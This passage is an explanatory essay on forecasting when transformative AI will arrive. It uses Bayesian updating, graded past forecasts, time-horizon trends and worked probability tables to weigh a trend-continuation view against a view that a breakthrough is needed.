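Algorithms that help only at large scale could also make progress faster than past experience suggests. Forethought points out that many methods with no value at 10²⁷ FLOP might become useful in training runs of 10³² FLOP, and nobody can tell from today's smaller runs how good those methods would be. If the missing breakthrough is one of them, AI researchers can't get its full benefit until training runs are large enough. At the measured growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, going from 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP would take about nine years.

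## Which observations would favor each view?

Smooth past progress fits both views. Known methods may have been improving steadily, or researchers may have kept making discoveries at a steady rate, in which case progress will slow as soon as a discovery takes much longer than usual. Epoch AI compared curves and could not even tell whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually in 2024.

An observation helps to decide between the views only if it was more likely under one than under the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

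new odds = old odds × P(E | trend) / P(E | breakthrough)

The odds are the probability of the trend-crossing view divided by the probability of the breakthrough view. P(E | trend) is the chance of observing E if the trend-crossing view is right, and P(E | breakthrough) is the chance of observing E if the breakthrough view is right.

Here is an example with invented figures. Someone who thinks the two views equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1. They think AI has a 70% chance of staying on trend for another year if the trend-crossing view is right, and a 50% chance if it is wrong. After a year on trend, the odds in favor of the trend-crossing view are only 1.4 to 1, or 58%. Reaching 6 to 1 would take more than five such years in a row, even if each year were independent evidence. It would take longer than that because the years aren't independent, since whatever kept AI on trend this year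 will probably still be there next year.

Now suppose the same person names an ability that transformative AI needs. They give it a 10% chance of staying flat through a hundredfold rise in training compute under the trend-crossing view, and a 60% chance under the breakthrough view. If the ability stays flat, the odds become 6 to 1 for the breakthrough view. If it improves, they become 2.25 to 1 for the trend-crossing view (90% against 40%). Either result is more informative than a year of progress on trend. But at the measured growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 3.6 years, so the result may come after the superhuman AI researcher that some forecasters expect in 2027.

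The figures also depend on what a person thinks AI lacks. Someone who thinks it lacks only continual learning would expect benchmark scores to keep rising even without it. For them, a year of on-trend scores may be equally likely under both views, in which case it should not change their mind.

Observations are more useful if they help show whether known methods are enough to build transformative AI. If those methods are enough, forecasts based on trends should keep coming true, and every ability that transformative AI needs should improve with scale. Progress should not depend on a few identifiable ideas, and gains on tasks a computer can check should carry over to open-ended work.

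### Forecasts made in advance

Anyone can find a curve that fits old data, so a forecast is a fairer test if it was written down beforehand. It also has to be precise. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts the chance of this at around 6%. The essay gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but says a more precise one with intermediate steps would have been better. Without those steps, nobody can score the forecast until early 2027.

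Cotra's forecast of January 2026 is much easier to score. The longest AI time horizon was then about five hours. She wrote that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, an increase of about 2.5 doublings compared with the roughly 2.3 Cotra had forecast.

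Her second forecast, made in March, was worse. She guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, though only four of them reliably. A 100-hour horizon is almost two doublings above November's figure, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate. She had moved too far from the trend because of one surprising model whose horizon was very uncertain.

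The measurements are too rough to show whether she was right to go above the trend in January. If the 30% correction for noisy task lengths that METR suggested in March also applied to the new tasks, 27 hours would become 19, almost exactly what the old trend implied. With the error that ErnestScribbler considered, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which rules out only the March guess.

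Cotra also expected Epoch AI's capabilities index to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. By June the best score was 162.5, slightly ahead of that pace. Her forecast was less accurate for an ability that had no trend to extrapolate. In January she was about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By October, AI had proved the result on the Riemann zeta function and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Whether this counts as "from scratch" is debatable, since people chose the problems, but AI clearly did more than she expected.

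This record supports the trend-crossing view only slightly, because few people who think transformative AI needs a breakthrough expected AI to stop improving at software tasks within a year.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made a more ambitious forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), later found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. Most of the scenario's descriptions of how people would use AI were on schedule.

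Some of the results behind this average differ widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. Time horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The time-horizon forecast therefore looks accurate when judged by the model run, but about 50% too fast when judged by the published curve.

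An error of this size changes the dates but doesn't suggest that progress has hit an obstacle. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029, and at 75%, around the end of 2028.

The direction of the errors is more informative. If the lack of a discovery were starting to hold AI back, forecasts from trends should mostly turn out too early, and increasingly so. *AI 2027* was too early about 2025, but Biological Anchors was far too late, and Cotra's January forecast was slightly too low. By November 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, according to Lifland and colleagues. These errors look more like mistakes about growth rates than signs that a trend is about to end.

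In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The leading companies, however, earned about twice the revenue the forecasters expected. Anyone who thinks benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is should have expected a score above the forecast and revenue below it.

But the 2025 predictions cover less than a year, and the scenario's boldest claims are about what happens after AI takes over research. Nobody can test those claims by checking how fast AI improved before then.

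### Abilities that stay flat

Chollet's first set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, shows that a lack of progress can be good evidence for the breakthrough view but a poor guide to timing. Scores barely rose between 2020 and the middle of 2024, even though training compute growing 3.6-fold a year increases about 170-fold in four years. By then, someone using the invented figures above would have put the odds at 6 to 1 in favor of a breakthrough.

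In one sense they would have been right, because larger models of the same kind had not been enough. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved most of the puzzles that December. An ability that does not improve suggests that something is missing, but the missing piece can arrive within a few months, and it may be an old technique that has only just become practical.

For a fair test of this kind, researchers should choose the ability in advance, since a few of the hundreds of benchmarks will always look stuck. They should also give partial credit. Finally, they should track the ability over a wide range of compute, since scores on Word in Context looked stuck at chance until PaLM.

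Tracking how well AI models learn a job over several months would help distinguish the two views. Employers could give each new model the same work for six months, correct it as they would a new employee, and compare its performance in the last month with the first. If the trend-crossing view is right, each generation should improve more over those six months than the one before, whether it learns by changing its weights or by keeping better notes. If generation after generation barely improved during the six months, Byrnes's argument that this kind of learning needs a different method would look much stronger.

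### A few ideas or many

Past gains are mixed evidence on whether progress depends on a few ideas. The transformer accounts for most of the reconstructed efficiency gain up to 2023, but gains since 2019 have come from many sources. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models is a better test because people made predictions about it before they knew how far it would go.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, in which horizons might have reached eight hours by August if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, so progress was roughly half again as fast, but there were no very large jumps. This counts somewhat against the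 idea that one powerful method was driving all the progress.

The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, noted that horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were now growing tenfold a year. Its prediction, which could still prove wrong, was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Without new chips, a method that uses 1% of the budget can grow a hundredfold, but one that uses half can only double. If reinforcement learning alone caused the speedup, the speedup should fade when reinforcement learning's share of the budget can't grow much further.

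The faster growth had not faded by November 2026. The time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. If growth stays this fast after reinforcement learning has become a large part of the budget, other improvements must be contributing, and the trend depends less on any one idea. A return to threefold growth a year would suggest that one idea had given progress a temporary boost. Going from a 27-hour horizon to a one-year horizon would then take about four years instead of two.

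Even a clear result about past progress would only partly settle the dispute. That progress might have come from a few large ideas even if no more are needed, or from many small ones even if the last step to transformative AI requires a large one.

### From checkable to open-ended work

How long a task AI can do depends heavily on how easy the work is to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person years or decades, provided the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. It predicted 90% reliability only for tasks that take a person hours or days. AI's translation of a 500,000-line program is the kind of result it predicted.

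A shorter time horizon on open-ended work than on software need not count much against the threshold view. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, with horizons that were longer or shorter than for software. If open-ended work follows the same pattern, its horizon will reach any given threshold a fixed time after software's does. If that delay keeps growing instead, the breakthrough view gains support.

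OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rough check. The company estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. If METR's formula also describes these tasks, with β at 0.86, and a typical one takes a person three hours, then the task was about four times as long as the 50% horizon in March and about 1.2 times as long in October. The horizon on OpenAI's own work would therefore have risen from about 45 minutes to about two and a half hours in seven months, doubling every four months, which is close to METR's 3.6 months. It would still be only about one-eleventh of 27 hours, which would delay a forecast by about a year.

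Naam found slow growth in the same company's data at an 80% success rate, where his figures imply a horizon of only about 12 minutes. The two results could both be right if agents are getting better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth of staff requests are impossible, no AI can succeed 80% of the time.

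The best test for 2027 may be one Cotra suggests, which is whether AI agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks can together complete projects of any length. She notes that few projects are a year long in the way that fixing a bug is an hour long, because a year of work usually divides into shorter pieces. Some agents might therefore divide up a project while others carried out the parts. At the recent rate, the 50% horizon will reach 80 hours in about May 2027, although dependable success will take longer.

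Cotra doubts that teams of agents can fully handle long projects by splitting them into parts, since splitting up a six-month project might itself take two months. But if they completed such projects, transformative AI might need much shorter time horizons than most forecasters assume. If they did each part well but kept losing track of the project's purpose, that would suggest they lack something people acquire by working on a project for months.

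### A forecast for someone who is unsure

Someone who can't choose between the views shouldn't average the dates they predict. In another invented example, which starts at the end of 2026, each view has a 50% chance of being right. If the trend-crossing view is right, transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 35% in 2028, 25% in 2029, 15% in 2030 and 5% in 2031. If transformative AI needs a breakthrough, it has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived before then.

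The median arrival date for transformative AI is late 2028 under the trend-crossing view and mid-2040 under the breakthrough view. The right way to combine the two views is to average their probabilities for each year. This gives a peak of about 20% in 2028, a median in early 2030, and a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive in 2058 or later. Averaging the two median dates instead gives 2034, a year in which the chance of arrival is less than 2%.

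Kokotajlo and colleagues had a forecast of this shape when they published *AI 2027*. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

If the early dates pass without transformative AI, the breakthrough view becomes more likely, because it always gave those dates a low probability.

| No arrival by the end of | Chance that AI needs a breakthrough | Median further wait | Median date |
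|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 3.3 years | Early 2030 |
| 2027 | 54% | 2.9 years | Late 2030 |
| 2028 | 67% | 5.6 years | 2034 |
| 2029 | 81% | 9.4 years | 2039 |
| 2030 | 94% | 12.4 years | 2043 |

One quiet year changes the forecast little, but over the three years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, the median date moves nine years later. A forecaster whose predicted date moves later by more than the time that has passed may therefore be reasoning correctly.

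The actual shift would be smaller, because a missed date can also mean that the threshold is higher than forecasters thought. The trend-crossing view should therefore also give some probability to later dates, and the probability of the view itself would fall more slowly than in the table. Other observations should count too. For example, three years of steady improvement in AI's ability to learn on the job would favor the trend-crossing view even if transformative AI had not arrived.

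The length of the tail depends mostly on the hazard rate. If AI researchers raised that rate from 5% to 15% a year, transformative AI would have a 90% chance of arriving by 2036 instead of 2058.
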